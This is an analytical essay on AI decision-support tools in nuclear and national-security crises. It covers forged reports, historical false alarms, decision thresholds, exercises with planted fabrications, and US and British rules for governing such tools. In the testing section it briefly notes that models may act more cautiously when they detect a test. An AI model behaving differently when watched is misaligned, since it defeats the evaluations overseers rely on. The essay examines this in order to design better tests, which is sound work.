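Suppose a tool describes a possible attack by the neighbour in which the brigade refuels, leaves its barracks at night, hides in a forest, receives its orders and fires on an airfield. Each added detail makes the whole story easier to imagine but less likely to happen. If each of the five steps has a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is about 17 percent.

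Officials who see this story in every exercise may start to treat it as a forecast. They might mistake an ordinary fuel convoy for the first step and put their forces on alert. If the neighbour saw the alert and moved its launchers to protect them, pictures of the move would enter the feed and seem to confirm the forecast. The pictures would be genuine, so checking for forgeries would not reveal the mistake.

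The argument relies mostly on invented crises. Tao's participants raised their own estimates of the danger after a false warning, but they saw a probability and a recommendation, not a detailed story. Payne's games offer some support for the idea that escalation could spiral if both sides rely on models. After one model threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

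The international relations scholars Holmes and Wheeler are more hopeful. A frightened leader may see only one motive for a neighbour's actions, whereas a detached adviser could suggest several, giving the leader more options for restraint. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they want AI to complement rather than replace human judgement, because AI cannot feel the fear or trust that influences people's decisions.

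Others see a role for AI in thinking about escalation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's most important effect will be to help people think differently about risk and bargaining. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate, but thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

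Deadlines and wording can change a model's advice even though it feels no fear. But Elbaum and Panter got much less escalation just by asking their model to think about de-escalation, which supports Holmes and Wheeler. The two sides may be describing different uses of the same tool. Asking it to show how the attack would unfold produces one vivid story, while the more neutral question suggested earlier, about what would distinguish an attack from an exercise or a bluff, gives analysts something to check. The case for a detached adviser is therefore stronger when the tool interprets the neighbour's motives than when it chooses the response.

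### Keeping recommendations separate

A service could require analysts to sign an assessment before anyone asks a tool for options. A second tool would draw up options from the signed assessment without seeing the original reports, so a forger's wording could not reach it directly. The assessment would have to include its caveats, because if it left out the possibility that the clerk was under hostile control, the second tool would plan as if the clerk were honest.

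The second tool should offer several options, one of which is always to wait for more information. For each option, it should name the report that, if false, would make that option a mistake. Staff could also repeat the request with different wording. If three answers propose an alert and two propose a strike, the minister should see that split, because a single answer would not show it.

The tool's recommendations are easier to defend when people have time to check them. Presenters at a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) worried less about AI outputs that people could check without time pressure than about those meant for rapid decisions. Planners could spend months criticising options that a model drafted in peacetime. A recommendation to strike within ten minutes leaves almost no time for checking, so this is when a false report is most likely to lead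 directly to action.

Separate tools would not stop a minister from typing "What should I do?" into a general chatbot. The service could make this less tempting if its own tool answered that question with the signed assessment and the name of an official who can discuss the options.

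## Deciding before the checks are finished

Tracing a report to its origin or waiting for a new satellite picture can take hours, and a minister may have only minutes. Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have faced this problem for decades. Two of their false alarms are useful examples because the machines failed in different ways.

### The American alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack for a computer test had somehow got into the live warning display, and that newspaper reports of a training tape loaded by mistake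 were inaccurate. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Officers could check the display because some sensors also sent their data directly to the other command posts. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the check in a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and warning satellites were working normally and had detected none. Officers noticed such anomalies within 60 seconds, and an emergency conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

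Six minutes was most of the time the president had to order retaliation, which Robert Gates, a former White House aide whose memoir the National Security Archive quotes, put at three to seven minutes. In Gates's account, William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Kimball (2019) dates these calls to a different false alarm, in June 1980.

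Other details are in dispute. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of American nuclear forces, but Kimball writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown was defending the warning system to the president, so his account may be too favourable. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, but the president was not on board.

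### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that had to validate such warnings. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensor, where it looked like the glow of rocket exhaust.

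Petrov had a second source of information. Satellite radar operators told him that they had registered no missiles, but they were only a support service, and his instructions were to decide from the computer readouts. It is unclear how informative their answer was so early in the alarm, because ground radars would also have shown nothing during the first half of a real attack. According to Forden and colleagues, ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left at most 15 minutes of warning. The Soviet Union had added the satellites that year to extend the warning to about 30 minutes.

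A full check of the system would have taken ten minutes, according to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *The story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet missile commander*. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, and that by then an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. He reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. The reasoning was sensible, but it would also have led him to dismiss the first five missiles of a larger attack. He later put the odds that the alarm was false at 50-50, and he was not sure he had been right until 23 minutes had passed.

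In 1979 the display was wrong but the sensors were right, so their data exposed the mistake. Rechecking the data in 1983 would have shown the same bright flashes, because the sensor itself was wrong. An AI tool can fail in either way. If a chatbot misreads a ship's manifest, someone can find the error by opening the manifest. But if the manifest is forged, the checker needs another kind of evidence.

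### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

American missile warning relies on dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two sensors that detect physically different things. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated the false alarms of June 1980, explains that satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and radars then track the missile as a solid object. Sunlight on a cloud produces the infrared signal the satellites look for but gives a radar nothing to track.

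The opposite error happened five weeks before the November alarm. One of three radars on the American West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon, according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The object was an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, Hart and Goldwater write. A second radar might have tracked the same debris and given the same warning, but a satellite would have detected no burning motor. Odom, who was on the conference call, told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

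For reports and images, the equivalent is a pair of items that a single mistake or a single deceiver could not easily have produced.

| First item | Weak confirmation | Stronger confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk says that the missile brigade has left | A second clerk in the same office | A satellite picture of empty sheds |
| A satellite picture shows launchers in a forest | Another picture, since dummy launchers would look the same | Intercepted radio traffic between the launcher crews |
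| A video shows an explosion in the capital | The same clip from another account | A call to the embassy there |
| An AI tool warns of an attack | A second tool that has read the same feed | Original reports from separate channels |

Requiring two kinds of source works less well for intelligence than for missile warning. Faking both the heat of a launch and a matching radar track would be very difficult, but a neighbouring country could give a clerk a false story and stage a telephone call on the same afternoon. The requirement therefore protects better against accidents than against deception.

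Some claims can also be supported by only one kind of evidence. Until the launchers move, for example, only an agent or an intercept may reveal an order to fire. A government that ignored every report without a second kind of source would miss some of its most valuable warnings. A more sensible rule would require two kinds of source before an irreversible action, but let ministers see warnings that have only one kind, with their grades attached.

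### How probable an attack must be

Even good confirmation leaves some doubt, so ministers need to know how probable an attack must be before they act. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, F the cost of acting on a false warning, and M the cost of ignoring a true one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F, because acting is a mistake only if the warning is false. The expected cost of not acting is pM. Acting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

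p > F / (F + M).

If a needless strike and a missed attack are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a needless strike is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent.

In the earlier example, mistaking three copies of one report for three independent reports turned a 27 percent chance of an attack into 95 percent. Only the wrong figure crosses the 90 percent threshold. With M set at 1 and F at 9, the expected loss at 95 percent is 0.45 from striking and 0.95 from holding back. At 27 percent, it is 6.57 from striking and 0.27 from holding back. The miscount makes the expected loss from striking look about half that from holding back, when it is 24 times as large.

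Nobody can measure F and M for a war, and ministers will disagree about them. But to use the formula, ministers have to state what they disagree about, and they can calculate different thresholds for different actions. If a needless alert is only a ninth as bad as being caught unprepared, the threshold for an alert is 10 percent, so a 27 percent chance of attack is more than enough to justify one. Ministers should discuss the thresholds before a crisis, because a frightened person can easily pick values of F and M that justify what they already want to do.

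### When waiting is worth its cost

The minister can also wait for a check. Suppose tonight's satellite picture will settle the matter, and the minister believes the mistaken 95 percent figure. Waiting does harm only if an attack is coming, and that harm is d, measured on the same scale as M. The expected harm is 0.95d for waiting and 0.45 for striking now, so waiting is better as long as d is below about 0.47. Even a minister fooled by the copies should therefore wait, unless a few hours' delay would do nearly half as much harm as ignoring the attack.

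Few pictures are this conclusive. If the picture is right nine times out of ten, the limit on d falls to about 0.36.

A check is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. Starting from the correct 27 percent, empty sheds in that picture would raise the probability of an attack to 77 percent, still short of the 90 percent needed for a strike. The minister should therefore not order a strike, whatever the picture shows. But launchers in their sheds would lower the probability to 4 percent, below the 10 percent threshold for an alert, so the same picture could justify ending an alert.

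Officials can take reversible steps on weaker evidence, because a false warning does less harm when they can undo their response. On 3 June 1980 a faulty circuit put random 2s into the missile counts in NORAD's messages, which should have read zero. Strategic Air Command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and when the display cleared, it told them to shut the engines down. If the warning had been true, starting early would have given the bombers a better chance of escaping.

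Forces that can survive an attack also reduce the harm that waiting could do. In the formula, they lower M, which raises the threshold for a strike. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies similar reasoning to whole arsenals. He expects states that are confident they could retaliate after a first strike to be less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation, though he stresses that there is little evidence yet.

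Reversible steps can still cause trouble. During the same June alarm, NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, but an American airborne command post still took off over the Pacific because the procedure was already under way. After that month's alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

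The other side may also see the response. The National Security Archive recounts that journalists asked whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might respond with their own and start a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. In the missile brigade case, quietly recalling air-defence crews from leave would be safer than moving missiles in view of the neighbour's satellites.

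Delay can also do harm by giving an adversary time to act. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human council and an AI council each represented the United States in a game about Taiwan. China invaded after the AI council acted cautiously, but backed down after the human council acted aggressively from early on. Each council played only one game, so this is very weak evidence that firmness works.

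### Planted doubt and ignored warnings

A neighbour planning a surprise attack wants ministers to wait, and it may be able to delay them without forging a report of peace. In the earlier calculation with three independent reports, raising the chance of fabrication from 10 to 30 percent cut the probability of an attack from 95 to 52 percent. A rumour that the neighbour has turned several agents could persuade ministers to use the 52 percent figure, well below the 90 percent threshold, even though every report was true. A clumsy forgery could have the same effect if its discovery made ministers doubt the genuine reports.

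Senators Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry about the false data of June 1980. The officers on duty recognised it quickly, but there was some confusion afterwards while they looked for its source. The senators asked whether the same officers would have coped if a burst of false data had come just before a real attack. People who have just seen a machine fail can easily take its next alarm for another failure.

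Officials may also dismiss a sincere message as manipulation. Five days after the 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message calling the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom judged the message "not a serious communication" and the start of a propaganda campaign, because the Soviet news agency was taking the same line. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the United States could not really blame the Soviets for worrying.

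Odom had grounds for suspicion, because NATO was about to decide whether to place new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. But a message can be both propaganda and a sincere warning, and Odom himself had been through a frightening false alarm the month before. An adversary's motive for sending a message does not settle whether its content is true. An official who calls an item fake or manipulative should have to give evidence, just as someone who relies on it does.

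Too many warnings can have the same result as planted doubt. In 1979 the American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and other events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and 78 about possible threats to North America. They coped by filtering in stages. Duty officers handled these conferences, more senior people joined only four times in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and no alarm ever led to the final conference, which would have included the president. Even so, Shulman wrote that "complacency" about false alerts disturbed him.

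If an AI tool marks a large share of its items "possibly synthetic", officials will learn to ignore the label and may then miss it on the item that matters. Analysts could handle most of these flags in the same staged way. The minister needs to see a flag only when removing the flagged item would move the probability across a threshold for action.

### Whether AI gives leaders more time

Supporters of military AI often promise faster decisions. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said in 2023 that AI could "help accelerate the speed of commanders' decisions" and make them more accurate.

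Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) give reasons to expect the opposite in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*. At a workshop for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, they presented technology and regional experts with an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room, so the AI gave them another opinion to consider.

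The scenario also included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that officials would lose time working out whether such a video was real, and that an angry public might demand a tougher response even after it was exposed as fake. The White House would then find it harder to wait, whatever its own analysts thought of the video.

This was a discussion among experts, not a test of serving leaders, and the published account doesn't report how much time anyone lost. The participants also saw a danger that people would defer to the AI. One compared having it at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because people might hesitate to contradict it. A group that defers may decide very quickly, as some people did in Tao's simulated nuclear crisis.

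Some delay may be useful in itself. A panellist at a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) argued that slow human channels, such as diplomacy, give states time to hold back from escalation. The report contrasts this with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy, which treats AI adoption as a race.

Horowitz thinks both sides may be right at different times. When a technology is new, people may expect too much of it and stop looking for errors, so a future Petrov might leave the judgement to the machine. Later, the tool may be better than its reputation, and people may lose time doubting sound advice. Contamination can disrupt this pattern by suddenly making a good tool unreliable.

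The two sides are also partly talking about different kinds of time. AI can shorten the time needed to collect and summarise reports, but it cannot slow a missile or bring a satellite overhead sooner. If a tool does twelve minutes of staff work in two, it frees ten minutes. Whether commanders use them for checking depends on the procedure, because they could instead decide ten minutes earlier.

Earlier warnings may also be harder to confirm. The Soviet satellites roughly doubled the warning time, but the extra 15 minutes came before the ground radars could detect anything. Similarly, a tool that uses fuel deliveries to predict an attack three days ahead gives ministers more time, but fuel deliveries are weaker evidence than launchers on the road.

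A tool could show ministers the latest time they can make each decision, next to the time each check will finish. Suppose the neighbour's launchers need six hours to get ready and the minister's aircraft need one hour to disperse. The minister can then wait up to five hours before ordering the dispersal, so a satellite picture due in three hours is worth waiting for.

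## Testing the tools and assigning responsibility

Before a crisis, a government can test how an AI tool handles forged reports by planting some in an exercise and tracking how far they get through the system. The results also affect who is to blame when a forgery reaches a minister, because an agency cannot claim it was unaware of weaknesses that its own tests revealed.

### An exercise with planted reports

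The organisers would create several thousand reports, images and intercepts about an invented crisis, because a language model's training data may include the outcome of a real one. Most of the items would be genuine, but the organisers would add known fabrications and known true warnings. The neighbour would attack in only some versions of the exercise.

The test should include several kinds of fabrication, such as a forged order, a genuine photograph with a false caption, one report copied through three channels, and a lie from two agents whom the neighbour controls. The organisers should report results for each kind, since an average could hide that a tool catches every copied report but no lying agents. No tool can reliably detect a lie from an agent with a good record, so a fabrication should count as a failure only if it reaches the briefing without a suitable warning.

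The organisers would also count how many caveats survive, how many true warnings go missing and how often events given an 80 percent probability happen, and they would record what the officials decide. Halfway through the test, they should announce that one agent was a fabricator and check whether the tool corrects every judgement that relied on that agent. American analysts failed to make such corrections for one of their sources on Iraq in 2002.

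Other analysts should work through the same contaminated feed without the tool, and the tool should also process a copy of the feed without the fabrications. Without these comparisons, nobody could tell whether a bad result came from the tool, the fabrications or an unusually hard crisis.

The tool's instructions and the officials' briefing should not reveal which items are under test, since models and officials may both be more cautious when they detect a test. The supplier should not see the planted items either, or it could train the tool to catch them. The exercise also needs its own copy of the system, because test data in a live system caused NORAD's false alarm of 1979.

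### What the results might look like

The table shows invented results for three versions of a tool. For each version, the organisers planted 100 fabrications and 100 true warnings, and officials played 20 exercises with an attack and 20 without one.

| Measure | Tool as delivered | Stricter filter | Stricter filter, with an analyst reviewing what it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications in the briefing without a warning (of 100) | 30 | 10 | 12 |
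| True warnings missing from the briefing (of 100) | 5 | 20 | 7 |
| Caveats that survived (%) | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Events rated 80 percent likely that happened (%) | 58 | 66 | 74 |
| Needless alerts (of 20 exercises without an attack) | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Missed attacks (of 20 exercises with one) | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Minutes to produce the briefing | 10 | 10 | 55 |

The stricter filter stops 20 more fabrications but loses 15 more true warnings. A supplier could present this filter as a clear improvement by quoting only the first row. The analyst recovers most of the lost warnings but adds 45 minutes.

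The choice between the first two versions depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common attacks are. Suppose a missed attack is as bad as nine needless alerts. Over the 40 exercises, the mistakes made by the tool as delivered were as bad as 8 + (1 × 9), or 17, needless alerts, and those made by the stricter filter were as bad as 3 + (5 × 9), or 48, so the tool as delivered seems much better.

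But half of the exercises ended in an attack, far more than in real life. If only 5 in 100 real crises do, the same error rates would give the tool as delivered 38 needless alerts and 0.25 missed attacks per 100 crises, for a weighted total of about 40. The stricter filter would have about 14 needless alerts and 1.25 missed attacks, for a total of about 26, so it would be the better choice. Organisers need to include many attacks to measure how often officials miss them, but they should adjust the totals to the real-life attack rate before anyone chooses a version.

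The differences in the officials' decisions are also too small to rely on. The gap between one missed attack in 20 and five in 20 could easily be chance, and detecting a difference that large reliably would take roughly 50 exercises with an attack for each version. Ministers do not have time for this, so their staff would have to take their place in most of the exercises. The rows that need only the tool are much easier to measure, and a service could rerun those tests overnight after every update.

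### Parts of the test that already exist

Researchers have already tried parts of this design. Shah and Ozgur planted an article, Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into real news, and Tao used false AI warnings. None of the three studies followed a planted item from the feed to an official's decision.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. It also asked for a plan that should include an AI test range. The memo defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions", which fairly describes a contaminated feed. The methods may be classified, so the public may not learn whether they involve planted reports.

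Federal law already requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set risk-based testing standards and provide secure places for testing, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*. In ICD 203, ODNI also requires every agency to review its finished analysis regularly against the tradecraft standards. These reviews could miss a forgery, because an assessment that relies on a forged report can still cite it correctly, weigh alternatives and argue clearly. Planted reports would give reviewers some cases in which they know the truth.

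The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI* points out that an AI system can function technically and still be unreliable or manipulated. An ordinary acceptance test would not reveal either problem, because it checks only that the software runs and answers sensible questions.

### The proposal to amend ICD 203

McMahon, a US government analyst then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, argued in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) that ICD 203 should address AI directly. McMahon also worked out what a generative tool would need to do to meet two of the directive's nine standards, those on separating information from judgements and on considering alternatives.

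The tool would have to cite and quote its sources so that an analyst could retrace its findings. If a surveillance team reported that a suspect had driven through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report those facts and not just that the suspect drove "evasively". If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. It should also explain why the alternatives were less convincing.

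McMahon thought tools might well meet these requirements but worried that analysts would let a tool's output replace their own judgement, as some office workers had in earlier studies. The proposed amendment would require analysts to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

This would make clear who owns the analysis but would do less against contamination. McMahon deliberately limited the wording to judgements and left out the large volumes of data that software processes beforehand. That is practical, since analysts often cannot know which programs have handled their material. But a triage tool could still discard a satellite picture that contradicts a forged report before any analyst sees it. Independent judgement is also little help if both the analyst and the tool have accepted the same forgery.

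McMahon also proposed a permanent working group on AI and analytic standards, and a pre-mortem, in which people imagine a future failure and work out its causes. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during a crisis, and a second would look for ways the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure. The second committee's findings would be a good source of fabrications for the exercise.

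The published text of ICD 203 does not mention AI, and its latest amendment only requires annual training on the standards. Another ODNI directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers much of what McMahon wanted. It makes staff responsible for analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Where relevant, the agencies' AI must also allow analysts to meet the standards on reasoning and sourcing.

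ICD 505 goes further than McMahon's amendment by requiring agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. Agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons. Most of the directive does not apply to free public chatbots that an agency uses lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst could therefore copy a free chatbot's answer into a report without having to label it under this directive.

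### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) banned agencies from distributing analysis based solely on AI outputs without enough warning for readers to know this. If Semafor is right that no person was involved in writing the CIA's first AI-generated report, it would have needed such a warning while the framework was in force.

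The framework also treated AI as "high-impact" when it was the sole means of producing finished analysis. Agencies then had to test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside its development team review it where practicable, and train its operators in how it could fail. They also had to guard against automation bias and check whether the system's data came from a reliable source. These requirements were sensible, but the word "solely" left a large gap. An agency could argue that the rules no longer applied once an analyst had rewritten a paragraph, even if the analyst had checked no sources.

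The framework is probably no longer in force. NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but ICD 505 describes the framework as a companion to that memorandum. NSPM-11 also ordered a replacement governance policy within 90 days, along with a classified annex, so some of the new rules may be secret.

The change also complicates ICD 505, whose rules on managing risk incorporate those of the two 2024 documents. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes ICD 505 but carries a notice that the agencies' policies are under review. The testing requirements in federal law are more secure because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

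Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memo as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy group EPIC criticizes the memo for giving agencies little detail on how to protect constitutional rights. The memo requires AI to be reliable and controllable, but its accountability section covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention false assessments that lead to war.

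Congress may restore some of the rules. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would put ICD 203 into law and order a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified. The bill would also fund research into how the agencies' use of AI could cause accidental escalation. Putting ICD 203 into law would make its standards harder for a future director to abandon, but perhaps also harder to update for AI.

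### The British proposals

In April 2024, Hughes and colleagues recommended a formal accreditation programme for AI in British intelligence analysis. Each model would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and come with a record of its known biases. The organisation using the model would test it on its own particular problem, and the programme would accredit that organisation's testing process.

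This division of work makes sense because a model that translates intercepts well may be poor at judging whether a neighbour will attack. But accreditation cannot be permanent. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 91 percent of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data diverged from their training data. An adversary who changes tactics could cause a similar decline much faster.

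Hughes and colleagues also recommend training for analysts, basic AI briefings for decision-makers and their staff, and optional expert briefings before high-stakes meetings, drawing on the government's network of chief scientific advisers. They suggest that the expert briefings may eventually become unnecessary as officials grow more comfortable with AI. Comfort seems the wrong test, because a long run of correct answers can make people both comfortable and less alert. The briefings should continue until exercises show that officials notice the AI's failures without them.

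It is unclear how much of this the government has adopted. In March 2025 the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets British analytic standards, published a new version of them. The new standards (PHIA, 2025) do not mention AI, so they contain neither the standard caveats nor the rule on when to tell ministers about AI that Hughes and colleagues wanted. Individual organisations can add their own rules, and some may have done so internally. Analysts must consider possible deception and record any methods they use, presumably including any AI tool, but they do not have to mention those methods in the assessment itself.

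### Who is responsible when a false report gets through

ICD 505 and the British proposals both hold the people who produce an assessment responsible for it, so nobody can simply blame the software for an error. But an individual analyst may have had no way to catch the error, so it is fairer to ask who could reasonably have prevented it.

An analyst who could have found a mistake by opening a cargo manifest, but did not, bears some responsibility. The agency bears more if it allowed only five minutes to check forty reports or bought the tool without testing it. It is also responsible if it leaves a known fabrication in the database.

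A supplier should answer for false claims about its tool's performance and for changes it did not disclose. Under NSPM-11, agencies must use contracts or other means to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help prevent undisclosed updates, which can make an official's experience of a tool out of date. But a supplier is not to blame if its tool accurately summarises a forged report, unless the supplier promised that the tool would detect such forgeries.

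The official is responsible for the decision, but the degree of responsibility depends on what he or she knew. Colin Powell, for example, had not heard about the doubts over Curveball. A minister who reads a warning and ignores it has a much weaker defence. The same is true of a minister who skips the analysts and asks a chatbot, because no one else had a chance to find the mistake. ICD 505 applies to the intelligence agencies, so it would not cover a president who questions Grok directly.

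Blaming people for every error would make errors harder to find. ICD 505 requires agencies to have procedures for reporting misuse of AI, including anonymous complaints when appropriate. An agency should treat an analyst who promptly reports an honest mistake much more leniently than one who hides it, because a prompt report may leave time to warn the minister.

### The records an inquiry would need

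Conflicting memories in the Curveball case and discarded notes in the Birmingham case left investigators with gaps. An inquiry into an AI-assisted decision would need at least the kinds of records those investigators lacked.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What did the tool read? | The documents it retrieved, as they stood at the time, with their origins and grades |
| What did the user ask? | The exact question, the tool's standing instructions and the earlier conversation |
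| What did the tool answer? | The full answer, the model version and the settings |
| Who changed the text? | Every draft, with the name of the person or program and any caveat that disappeared |
| What did the minister hear? | A note of the spoken briefing, written the same day |
| Why did the minister act? | The minister's estimates before and after the advice, the threshold for action and the reasons |

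The service has to keep the tool's original answer because the model may answer differently the next day, and the supplier may later replace the model.

Existing rules cover some of the items in the table. ICD 505 requires AI systems to be auditable, sets up a central register of models and asks agencies to keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. PHIA tells British analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment, including evidence that contradicts it. An inquiry can use a register of models to find out which system an agency used, but not what output a minister received on a particular night.

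Such detailed records would be very valuable to a foreign spy, and officials who know that every question is recorded may turn to private conversations or their own phones. Strict limits on access would help with both problems, but someone independent must be able to read the records. The House version of the 2027 intelligence bill would give the agencies' inspector general new authorities, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

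### Whether the checks cost too much time

The main objection to all this is that rivals will not wait. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and the CIA director, as quoted by DiMolfetta, also put speed first. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that checking AI outputs by hand could use up all the time the tools save. In the invented results, the version with an analyst takes 55 minutes, which is too long if the minister has only 20.

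But a service can do much of the work before a crisis. It can test its tools, train officials, agree on thresholds for action, set up automatic records and decide which items an analyst must review when time is short. If the analyst checked only the removed items that could change the minister's decision, the 55 minutes might fall to 15.

Under the 2024 framework, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year if the safeguard would seriously impede critical operations, but had to explain why in writing and tell the agency's head within three days. A similar rule would let an intelligence service act quickly in an emergency while keeping a record of the checks it skipped.

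Frequent updates are harder to deal with. NSPM-11 calls for the newest models to be available to national-security staff "without delay", and each new model may fail in different ways from the one officials trained with. The automated part of the test could run overnight, but exercises with people would take weeks. In the meantime, a service could use the new model for translation and triage, where analysts can check its output against the originals, and keep the older, tested model for crisis assessments.
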